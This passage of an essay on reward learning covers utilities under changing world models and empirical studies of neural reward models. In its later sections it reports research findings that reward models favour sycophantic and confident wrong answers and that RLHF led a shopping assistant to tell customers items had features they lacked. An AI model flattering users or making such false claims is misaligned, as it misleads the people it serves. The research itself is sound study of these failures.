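Strotz had reached a similar difficulty by 1955. He compared a person over time to an endless series of different individuals, and concluded that "consumer sovereignty" has no meaning when they disagree. He suggested trusting a well-informed person's decisions about her future as long as none of the consequences is near, such as a decision today about how much to save starting a couple of years from now. This amounts to a privileged reward, which is sensible for the woman with the savings bond, whose only problem is impatience, but would not help Derek, who has wanted to be a poet all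 along.

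## Rewards defined on a world model that changes

A learner that improves its world model can start pursuing something other than what a person wants, even if the person's tastes never change. If the new model has different states, the learner has to assign rewards to them, and the old feedback may not determine what those rewards should be.

### A patient who seems to recover

Suppose a system learns to choose treatments from doctors' comparisons of patients. Its world model has one variable for health, and the comparisons lead to a reward of 1 for "well" and 0 for "ill". Researchers then replace this variable with two, one for symptoms and one for infection. In every patient on record, the two went together. At least two rewards on the new model agree with the old one about all of these patients:

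| Patient | Old state | Reward for no symptoms | Reward for no infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms, no infection | Well | 1 | 1 |
| Symptoms, infection | Ill | 0 | 0 |
| No symptoms, infection | Not on record | 1 | 0 |
| Symptoms, no infection | Not on record | 0 | 1 |

No number of past comparisons can separate the two.

The choice matters once a drug appears that only hides symptoms. Suppose it hides them in 95 per cent of patients, while an antibiotic clears up both symptoms and infection in 80 per cent and does nothing for the rest. The antibiotic scores 0.8 under either reward, while the new drug scores 0.95 under the first and 0 under the second. A learner that assigns the two rewards equal probability calculates an expected score of 0.475 for the new drug and stays with the antibiotic, but it would switch if its probability for the first reward were above 0.84. The doctors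 may never have wanted to hide an infection, but nobody has asked them, so that probability comes entirely from the learner's prior.

### Translating a utility function

A model's ontology is the set of states and objects it contains. An agent whose goal refers to an old ontology needs a translation of that goal before it can plan with a new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to compute this translation. The paper's motivating example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If a quantum model without atoms replaces the agent's classical model, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

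His method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The agent can then score a new state by translating it with φ and applying U, the utility function on the old states. The map can be uncertain. If a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. In symbols, the first and last of these conditions are

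φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁ for each action, and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

where T contains a model's transition probabilities, A contains its probabilities for sensor readings, and 0 and 1 stand for old and new. The map back, φ⁻¹, need not be an exact inverse. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as small as it can.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as one would hope. If the agent had wanted to stand in the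 second position from the left, the new second position would have got 1 and the new middle one about 0.5.

The patient is a harder case. Suppose the old model gives a normal temperature a probability of 0.95 in well patients and 0.1 in ill ones, and that a patient with a hidden infection always has a normal temperature. Matching hidden infection to "well" then adds −log 0.95 = 0.05 to the sensor mismatch, while matching it to "ill" adds −log 0.1 = 2.3. But if patients with hidden infections tend to relapse, the transitions favor matching to "ill", because well patients seldom fall ill. Which match has the lower total error depends on the sizes of these errors, and even on how many actions the model lists, since each action adds its own transition terms. These quantities are unrelated to why doctors want patients to recover, so a good structural match can identify the new counterpart of an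 old state but can't determine what matters about a state that has split.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and hopes that others will develop better ones. It covers only models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining utility on sensor readings, which don't depend on the agent's ontology, as in Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. He rejects this because readings are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and an agent may manipulate them. For example, a reward for normal thermometer readings would favour the drug that hides symptoms.

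### Values that refer to a person's own model

The person giving feedback also has a model of the world, and her values refer to things in that model. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* considers this difficulty for an idealised person who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Her utility depends mostly on latent variables, things she infers but does not observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. She wants the stranger to be happy, not just to believe that the stranger is happy. But "happy" is a variable in her model, which may be wrong.

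A learner that uses her model will repeat her mistakes about how the world works, but if it uses a better model, the inputs to her utility function may not exist there. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. A physician who wanted to balance his patients' humours would pose a similar problem for a modern medical system.

Asking for more feedback doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. She ranks a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but she can't account for mass killings that the pictures don't show. The system may conclude that she objects to killings only when they are publicized. If it asks her to rank its possible actions instead, she has to predict their effects with her own model, which may be unable to represent them. Premodern people, for example,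 would have struggled to rank proposals for genetic engineering. Her everyday choices also give no evidence of how much she values the happiness of people she can never affect.

The problem is sometimes tractable. Wentworth points out that examining one tree tells you about others, so "tree" refers to a pattern that is useful for prediction, and an observer with a very different model could find the same pattern. A learner can look for the pattern in the world that best explains how a person uses a concept. This would work for trees and would presumably show that ghosts and humours correspond to nothing in the world.

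"Recovered" falls between these cases. The doctors' concept corresponds to something real, but it fits the absence of symptoms and the absence of infection equally well, because their patients never had one without the other. Someone has to explain the distinction to the doctors and ask which they care about. Their answer would be new feedback, and they might have to think about it, because they may never have had a preference either way.

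### Attaching value to events

Abram Demski thinks that part of the trouble comes from treating utility as a function of complete worlds. He calls this the "reductive utility" view in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. On this view, a world is a full physical description of the universe, and utility assigns each world a number that a computer could calculate to any precision. An agent that cares whether patients recover must then have a rule for detecting recovery in an arrangement of particles, and must replace that rule whenever its theory of physics changes.

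He proposes to start from Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, which assigns desirabilities directly to propositions, or events. "The patient recovers" can then have a desirability without anyone specifying what it amounts to in particles, and the theory doesn't require complete worlds. If we later divide the event into parts, its desirability only has to equal the average of theirs.

This removes the need to rewrite everything when physics changes, but it leaves the doctors' question open. Say recovery has a desirability of 1, on a scale where staying ill has 0, and the doctors come to think that an infection lingers in 1 per cent of recoveries. If they keep the 1, the new desirabilities x (no infection) and y (lingering infection) must satisfy

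0.99x + 0.01y = 1

Both x and y could be 1, or x could be 1.01 and y could be 0. Both assignments are coherent, but a drug that always leaves the infection in place would be worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

A reviewer whose critique was published with the post agrees that changing ontologies are a real problem for the reductive view, but thinks that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers "some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would specify the language of the propositions and how desirabilities change with observations, and prove something useful about the result. Demski hopes to get this from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, but the reviewer finds no proof that it will work. The reviewer also argues that one can solve the problem and still keep a utility function, citing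 infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that changes how agents take expectations and has its own caveats.

The other disagreement is about computability. In Demski's example, an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate this utility from a complete history, because the push could still come after any number of days without one. An agent that values events needs only a probability that it will ever push the button, which it can lower each day that it doesn't. The reviewer replies with a case where this probability is uncomputable too. Someone picks a computer program at random and pushes the button on day n exactly when the program halts after n steps. One can compute the probability of any finite run of days, but not the probability that the push ever comes.

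Demski later wrote that he had combined several separate points into a "false dichotomy for illustration". Separating them helps his case, because one can value events directly without needing uncomputable utilities. Valuing events is useful for a reward learner because feedback can apply to "the patient recovers" without a full description of the patient. But if the world model later divides that event into more specific ones, someone still has to say what those are worth.

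### What stays fixed when awareness grows

Economists study a related change called growing awareness, in which someone conceives of possibilities she had not thought of before. Bayes' rule doesn't apply because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, construct the list of possibilities, called states, from the available acts and their possible outcomes. Each state specifies what every act would lead to. With two drugs and two outcomes, there are four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine. Discovering a third drug instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two according to what the new drug would do.

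Under Karni and Vierø's axioms, a person's ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes stays the same, so the utilities of those outcomes do too. The probabilities of the old states also keep their ratios to one another. Suppose a doctor thinks a drug will cure a patient with probability 0.6 and leave him ill with probability 0.4, and then learns that it can cause deafness. If she gives deafness a probability of 0.1, the others become 0.54 and 0.36, still in the ratio of 3 to 2. The theory doesn't determine the 0.1 or how bad deafness is. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply the prior either.

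A reward learner could follow the same policy by keeping its rewards for the old states and asking people only about the new ones. This is sensible for deafness, but it doesn't help with the hidden infection, because "recovered" is no longer a single outcome on the new list, and the axiom about lotteries covers only outcomes on both lists. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, allows outcomes to become finer, but his rule for utilities, which lets only their zero and unit change, also applies only to outcomes that the change in awareness does not affect.

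Keeping the ratios of probabilities fixed is not always right either. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the language could be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. She therefore raises the probability of a thriller relative to a comedy, which seems rational. One could say that she first became aware of the distinction, with the ratio unchanged, and then learned something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing happens to prompt the second step.

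Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, defends a different division into stages, in which a person first revises her set of possibilities and then extends her beliefs to it. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks orthodox Bayesianism can handle growth in awareness if we treat all of it as drawing finer distinctions. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even slight doubts about her prior may not appear to keep the ratios, because a new idea can lead her to replace that prior.

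### Learned variables that move

In the examples so far, people chose the variables. A neural world model usually learns its own variables by training to predict observations. It encodes an observation as a list of numbers z, predicts how z will change, and decodes the result into the predicted next observation. Designers can then fit a reward to these numbers, such as r = w · z, where w is a list of weights.

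The prediction task does not tie z to one set of coordinates. If further training replaces z with Mz, where M is an invertible matrix, the decoder and the transitions can change to compensate, so that every prediction stays the same. The reward, however, changes unless w changes too. Say a well patient has the code (1, 0), an ill one has (0, 1), and w is (1, 0), so that their rewards are 1 and 0. If training rotates the codes clockwise by 30 degrees, the rewards become 0.87 and 0.5. At 45 degrees they are equal, and just beyond that the ill patient gets the higher reward, although the system's predictions are as good as before and nobody has given it any feedback. This follows from the algebra and does not establish how far the variables move in a working system.

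If developers have kept the original observations and the choices people made, they can correct for this kind of change completely by encoding the observations again with the new model and fitting new reward weights. The old codes alone are not enough, because developers cannot tell which new codes they correspond to. If the old encoder still exists, developers can estimate M by running both encoders on the same observations, which is much easier than finding de Blanc's map from the structure of two models.

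Developers can also freeze the old encoder and use it only to calculate rewards. The reward then keeps its meaning, but it can't use distinctions the world model learns later. If the old encoder gives the same code to a cured patient and one with a hidden infection, the frozen reward will favour the drug that hides symptoms. Developers can instead train the reward and the world model together, but the reward will still learn about hidden infections only if the feedback includes them.

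Refitting has the same limit, and it can hide an arbitrary choice. Suppose the new model has separate numbers for symptoms and infection, each 0 or 1, and the fitting procedure favors small weights, as many do. Since the old records don't distinguish symptoms from infection, the procedure divides the penalty for illness equally between them. A hidden infection then gets a reward of 0.5, and the system chooses the antibiotic. If the model instead represents infection on a scale from 0 to 0.1, the same procedure puts almost the whole penalty on symptoms. A hidden infection then gets a reward of 0.99, the drug that hides symptoms scores 0.94, and the system chooses that drug over the antibiotic.

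Asking doctors to compare a cured patient with one whose infection the drug has hidden would help settle this choice, whereas more comparisons of the old kind would not. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a doctor who cares only about symptoms picks the cured patient half the time, and one who cares only about infection picks him 73 per cent of the time. A single answer is weak evidence, but a few dozen would usually be enough to tell which the doctors care about, as long as they can see both the patient and the test results.

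## What a neural reward model learns

The rewards in the last section were weighted sums of a few numbers, such as one for symptoms and one for infection, and developers could inspect each weight. The neural reward model behind a chatbot gives each response a single score, which has to reflect everything an evaluator cared about when she compared responses, including whether she thought a claim was true and how much she would mind if it were false. Facts and values can get mixed up in this score because the comparisons may fit more than one way of separating them, and the network may have no separate parameters for each. Training on comparisons may also change the network's factual judgements along with its values.

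### Truth times value

Suppose an evaluator scores an answer by multiplying the probability she gives it of being true by how much she values a true answer. A false answer and "I don't know" are both worth 0 to her. If a reward model scores an answer 1.8, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she will pick it over "I don't know" 86 per cent of the time. That score could come from a probability of 0.9 and a value of 2, or a probability of 0.6 and a value of 3. Comparing more answers may not show which pair is right, because multiplying every probability by two-thirds and every value by 1.5 leaves all the scores the same. But no probability can exceed 1, so a score above 2 would rule out a value of 2.

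The division matters when new evidence comes in. Suppose a reliable source confirms the answer, and the alternative is a kind message that scores 2.5 and makes no factual claims. If she values truth at 2, the answer's score should rise to 2 and the kind message is still better, but if she values truth at 3, the answer should score 3 and be preferred. A reward model that fits all the old comparisons perfectly could still predict the wrong preference here.

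Including answers that nobody doubts would help separate the rater's preferences from her beliefs. If she is certain that Paris is the capital of France, the score she gives that answer shows how much she values truth. But this carries over to other answers only if she values truth equally on every topic, and she presumably cares more about the dose of a medicine than about a capital city. This is the same problem as state-dependent utility, with topics in place of states.

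### What the evaluator expects to happen next

A reward model can also learn evaluators' beliefs about what a response will lead to. The following derivation combines bootstrapped return with potential shaping and does not come from any of the cited works.

Let s be the conversation up to the end of the prompt and s′ the conversation once it includes a response. Under bootstrapped return, the evaluator's score for the response is r(s, s′) + V(s′), where V is her estimate of how well things will go from there. Now pick any function F that assigns a number to each conversation, and define a new reward and a new estimate:

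r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + F(s′) − F(s)

V′(s′) = V(s′) − F(s′)

The new score, r′ + V′, is the old one minus F(s). Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so F(s) is the same for both and the difference between their scores doesn't change. Comparisons therefore can't distinguish the two accounts. If F is V, V′ is zero everywhere and the reward contains all her expectations.

Suppose a user's computer keeps freezing. One response gives him a command that clears temporary files, and another tells him to back up his data and replace the disk. The evaluator finds the first easier to read and also expects it to work better. For the second account, let V(s) be 1.

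| | Clear the files | Replace the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 1 | 0.5 |
| Her estimate V of what follows | 2 | 1 |
| Score | 3 | 1.5 |
| Reward r′, with F = V | 2 | 0.5 |
| Estimate V′ | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 2 | 0.5 |

Either way, clearing the files leads by 1.5, and she picks it 82 per cent of the time. Now suppose she was right about the disk, but clearing the files achieves nothing, so what follows is really worth 0. If a learner adds the true figures to r, it gets 1 for the files and 1.5 for the disk, and recommends the disk. If it adds them to r′, it gets 2 and 1.5, and recommends clearing the files, because r′ includes her mistake and correcting the world model does not remove it.

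An ordinary RLHF reward model has no V, so if evaluators judge in this way, all their expectations end up in the reward. Potential shaping is harmless only if F is zero where the episode ends. In RLHF, the episode normally ends right after the response, when the evaluators' expectations are not zero. F(s′) therefore stays in the score, and the language model is trained to write responses that evaluators expect to work.

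Comparisons between responses to different prompts would rule out this shift, but not a simpler shift without F(s). To rule out both, evaluators would also have to compare multi-turn conversations. Marklund and Van Roy's theorem avoids this problem because it allows clips of any length from any starting point.

There is some evidence that expectations affect comparisons. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about what an agent could do changed which of its behaviours they preferred. In the paper's example of the harm, an evaluator favours the start of a path because she wrongly believes the agent will act optimally after training, and the trained agent does worse than it would have on another path. The experiment concerned agents following paths, so it doesn't show how large the effect is when people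 compare written answers.

### A score without separate parts

Even if the data did separate facts from values, a neural reward model has no obvious place to keep them apart. A typical one runs the prompt x and the response y through a pretrained language model and takes the list of numbers, h, that the last layer computes at the end of the text. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

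r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

The weights w, often called the reward head, are the only part added to the pretrained model. Pretraining shaped h for predicting the next word, so h carries information about grammar, topic, tone and truth. Training on comparisons usually adjusts the weights that compute h as well as w.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the reward head too. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the mathematics behind it. If λ is the strength of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, then the best possible trained model is

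π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, just as F(s) did. DPO puts the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the language model until its own probabilities fit the comparisons. If λ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the chosen response's reward is higher by 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14. The model then predicts that evaluators will pick it 53 per cent of the time.

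After DPO, the language model is the reward model. Tone and length affect the probability it assigns to a sentence, so that probability is not its credence that the sentence is true. But the same probabilities determine which claims appear in its output. If evaluators choose a cheerful response with a wrong date over a dull one with the right date, DPO makes the cheerful response, including its wrong date, more likely relative to the dull one.

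### Values inherited from pretraining

If a reward model's values came only from the comparisons, two models trained on the same comparisons should have much the same values. To test this, Christian and colleagues first examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and the others on Meta's Llama 3 family. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the same question about the worst thing. Psychologists have compiled lists of words related to agency, or individual achievement ("freedom", "success"), and communion, or relationships ("love", "friends").

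The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten highest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

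The same split appeared in the underlying language models. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each word as an answer. Llama favoured agency words and Gemma favoured communion words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also used the DPO formula to treat the difference between two language models as a reward, as if one model had been trained into the other. The raw formula gives extreme scores to junk that neither model would produce, so they multiplied each word's score by its average probability under the two models. To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and it recovered all ten. They then compared every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs.

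Those ten reward models came from different developers and were trained on different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used identical comparisons and settings for both.

| Comparisons | Base models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 77,000 (Skywork) | Llama, Gemma | The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing |
| 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Llama, Gemma | More data shrank the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate it |
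| About 100,000 | Qwen against each of the others | The gap did not close |
| Over 630,000 (models from other developers) | Llama, Gemma | A large gap remained |

The source of the data made little difference. The models in the last row are weaker evidence than the others because their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. The method may also preserve the base model's biases.

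These experiments are good evidence that the base model affects the reward, since nothing else differed between the matched runs. They also bear on how facts and values mix, because a pretrained model's probability for a word predicts what people write. That prediction, or something that produces it, seems to carry over into what the reward model values. But the results cover only one-word answers, a few dimensions of value and, in the controlled runs, small models. Christian and colleagues say that interpretability research would have to show how the values carry over. Perhaps the comparisons contain little about freedom and love, so the base model has more influence there, as a prior does when there is little evidence.

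*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, an earlier study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), shows other traces of the base model. Ten open reward models scored every token (a word or a piece of one) in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about the greatest thing. That was about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. Models with similar training differed a good deal, even when they came from the same developer. Their scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, and asking about the worst thing reversed this, which resembles framing effects in people. The models also scored common words too highly. Word frequency is a fact about language, and people don't express a view about it when they prefer one answer to another.

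The models also gave low scores to words for certain groups, such as "Black people" and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful content. If evaluators reject responses in which a group's name appears alongside abuse, a network can learn to penalise the name. The low scores would then look like a value, but they would result from a mistake about why evaluators rejected the responses.

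Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose opinions reward models favour. She gave seven open models multiple-choice questions from surveys and turned their scores for the options into probabilities with the exponential formula behind Bradley–Terry. She then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely these probabilities matched the answers of different groups of people. On one dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. The models differed much less in which groups they matched best. In a set of American surveys, the rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups, 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

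Survey answers about science or politics depend on factual beliefs as well as values, so these scores can't show which of the two a model shares with a group. Elle's tests of stereotypes come closer to measuring factual judgement. In one question, witnesses see a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing, and the model scores answers about who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Some models tended to favour the stereotyped answer and others the correct one. A model that favours the stereotyped answer rewards a factual claim without evidence, whatever values its developers intended.

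### Rewards for agreeable and confident falsehoods

Questions with known answers give a cleaner test. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a standard leaderboard, on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They kept only the questions where a model scored the right answer highest. Then they added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked how often the model scored that answer highest.

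| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Llama 8B (AllenAI) | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Qwen 0.6B (Skywork) | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama 8B (Skywork) | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Qwen 8B (Skywork) | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Without a suggestion, every model would score 0 in the middle column and 100 in the last. The DeBERTa model, the oldest of the five, does badly even when the user's suggestion is correct, so its 63 per cent may partly reflect a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. Such sensitivity can't explain much of AllenAI's 58 per cent, because a correct suggestion hardly changed that model's results.

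Fein and colleagues also added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A sensible ranking, from best to worst, would be plain correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong. All five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested how public reward models score whole responses. For each factual question to which a user had added a mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Shapira and colleagues then generated several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates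 increased, the selected response agreed with the mistake more often on questions where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less often on the others.

The exact solution for RLHF above shows why. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 20 per cent of the time, and every agreeing response scores 1 more than every correction. With λ at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, which raises the share of agreeing responses to 40 per cent. With λ at 0.5, the share rises to 65 per cent.

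"Causal confusion", which Pim de Haan and colleagues described in 2019 in programs that learn by imitation, may explain part of this. A program that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard brake light can learn to brake when the light is on, because the two always go together in the recordings. In 2022 Jeremy Tien and colleagues found similar errors in rewards learned from comparisons. Some of these rewards predicted new comparisons well but led to poor behaviour when a program maximised them. Users are presumably right more often than not, so agreeing with them and telling the truth mostly go together in preference data, and a network can learn to reward agreement instead of truth.

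However, a reward model may favor answers that agree with the user without valuing agreement itself. Suppose a true answer is worth 2, and the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so their scores are 1.6 and 0.2. After the user suggests the wrong answer, its score is 0.2 higher than the right answer's. The model may have added 1.6 for agreement, making the scores 1.6 and 1.8. Or it may have treated the suggestion as evidence and changed the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55, making the scores 0.9 and 1.1. In the first case the model has the wrong values, while in the second it updates too much on weak evidence.

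Changing who makes the claim could distinguish over-updating from a bonus for agreeing with the user, since that bonus should not apply to a stranger's claims. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) ran this test on language models. The models moved towards claims from every kind of source, and moved further when the source seemed more reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often than the user. Deference to users and deference to other sources also drew on overlapping weights. This is good evidence that over-updating plays a large part in the behaviour of language models. It does not rule out a bonus for agreement, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a reward model.

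The evaluators' own motives are ambiguous in the same way. Shapira and colleagues note that a rater may choose an agreeing response because it feels supportive, or because she shares the user's mistake. The first reason is a value and the second is a false belief, but both raise the reward for agreement. They suspect that the false belief matters more when the rater also wrote the prompt, because the user's misconceptions are then her own. If so, having other people rate the responses would make the reward less sycophantic. They have not tested this conjecture.

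Shapira and colleagues also show that, in the simplest case, what the reward will favour depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing response. Counting votes isn't enough to predict it. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters choose agreement 60 per cent of the time, and in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous, they choose it 1 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, which average to −0.09. The learned reward will therefore favour corrections on average, even though agreement gets most of the votes in nine of the ten pairs.

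### Whether learning a reward changes factual judgements

Training on preferences could change what a network represents as true, although nothing so far shows that it does. Suppose training can adjust both the answer's probability of 0.9 and its value of 2. To raise the score, gradient descent moves each number in proportion to its effect on the score, which is 2 per unit of probability and 0.9 per unit of value. A step that raises the value by 0.009 therefore raises the probability by 0.02. Even if the evaluator chose the answer only for its friendly tone, the network now assigns a higher probability to its claim, which also raises the scores of other responses that make the same claim.

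A real network has no single number for the truth of a claim, so the example shows only that the loss allows such a change. No one seems to have published a measurement of this change in reward models. The closest evidence comes from comparing language models before and after training.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant. A customer asks for some feature, and the assistant knows that the cheapest item has it, knows that the item lacks it, or has no information. The table shows how often a Llama 3 8B model told the customer that the item had the feature.

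| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probability it gave each option in a multiple-choice question about the same matter. These estimates changed much less than the model's claims did. The researchers conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. This suggests that RLHF can change what a model says while leaving most of its factual judgement intact. But the training aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction, which is an extreme case. Multiple-choice answers are also model outputs, so they may not show what the model believes.

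Other researchers look inside the network with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a property such as truth from the numbers in the network's layers. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), truth probes trained on a base model work about as well on its assistant version. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their assistant versions on whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models did not use this information when they answered, and the later training made them use it.

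On another task, telling human writing from AI writing, the later training made Laubrock's models worse on average, although probes could still distinguish the two. In both tasks, training mainly changed how the models turned their representations into answers. In the two models where he could trace the effect on authorship judgements stage by stage, it arose while the models were learning to imitate example dialogues, not while they were learning from preferences. Someone who compares a base model with a finished assistant may therefore attribute to preference learning a change that happened at an earlier stage.

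In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) got language models to adopt characters with outdated beliefs, such as an Aristotle who denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on the representation of truth that probes measured. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, shifted that representation a great deal across many topics. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model to retract its errors brought its internal belief scores closer to the facts.

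Training on one kind of behaviour can change what a network represents as true, but it often doesn't. General measures of change in the network cannot show whether it did. *MENTIS* (2026) tracks how directions inside a network turn between instruction tuning and preference training, and calls this "belief change". It warns, however, that the term does not mean the model has revised a belief as a person would.

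None of these studies shows what happens in a reward model, which is trained to produce a score, not to answer questions. Just as a language model can keep a fact but learn not to mention it, a reward model can keep a fact but give it less weight in the score. However, nothing in its training requires it to keep facts that no longer help predict comparisons. Reward models that keep the base model's ability to generate text would be easier to test, because researchers could ask them the same factual questions before and after training.

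### Is separate behaviour enough?

One could reply that it doesn't matter where a network stores its facts and values, as long as it behaves as if they were separate. Decision theorists identify a person's credences by how her choices would change if her evidence did, without looking for them in her brain. By this standard, a reward model separates facts from values if evidence against a claim lowers the score of responses that assert it but doesn't change the rewards for tone and clarity. Likewise, a request for a friendlier tone should change how the model scores tone but not whether it ranks true answers above false ones.

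This is a better standard than requiring separate parameters, which would guarantee little. A network could have one output for probability and another for value, and training on comparisons could still give a probability of 0.6 and a value of 3 when the correct numbers are 0.9 and 2, which have the same product.

Current reward models only partly meet the standard. A user's suggestion is weak evidence, yet it overturned 24 to 63 per cent of correct rankings in Fein and colleagues' tests. Hedging also moved wrong answers above right ones, although it changes only how confident an answer sounds. Prompting a reward model to use different values does not reliably work either, since Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer reward models away from their social biases.

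Evidence from interventions inside the network is more mixed. Fein and colleagues computed the average difference in h between hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then removed that direction from h. Afterwards, every model favoured plain answers on questions it got right and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. The models evidently contained information about their own reliability, which a general preference for confidence had obscured.

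When Fein and colleagues instead labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence, removing the matching directions raised the correlation between the label a model rewarded and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork's Llama model. In the Llama model, those directions must have carried real information about correctness. For agreement with the user, no edit of this kind reduced agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. This shows that a single direction cannot separate agreement from truth in these models, though a more complicated intervention might.

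The defence also has to cover learning. As the gradient example shows, a reward model could respond correctly to every change in its input and still change its factual judgements the next time developers train it on comparisons. Further training is the intervention that matters most for a system that keeps revising its reward. Researchers could test its effect by training a reward model on pairs of responses that make the same claims in different tones, then checking whether the model's ranking of true and false answers has changed. If it has not, it would matter little in practice that the same weights encode both facts and values.

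## Methods for separating facts from values in reward models

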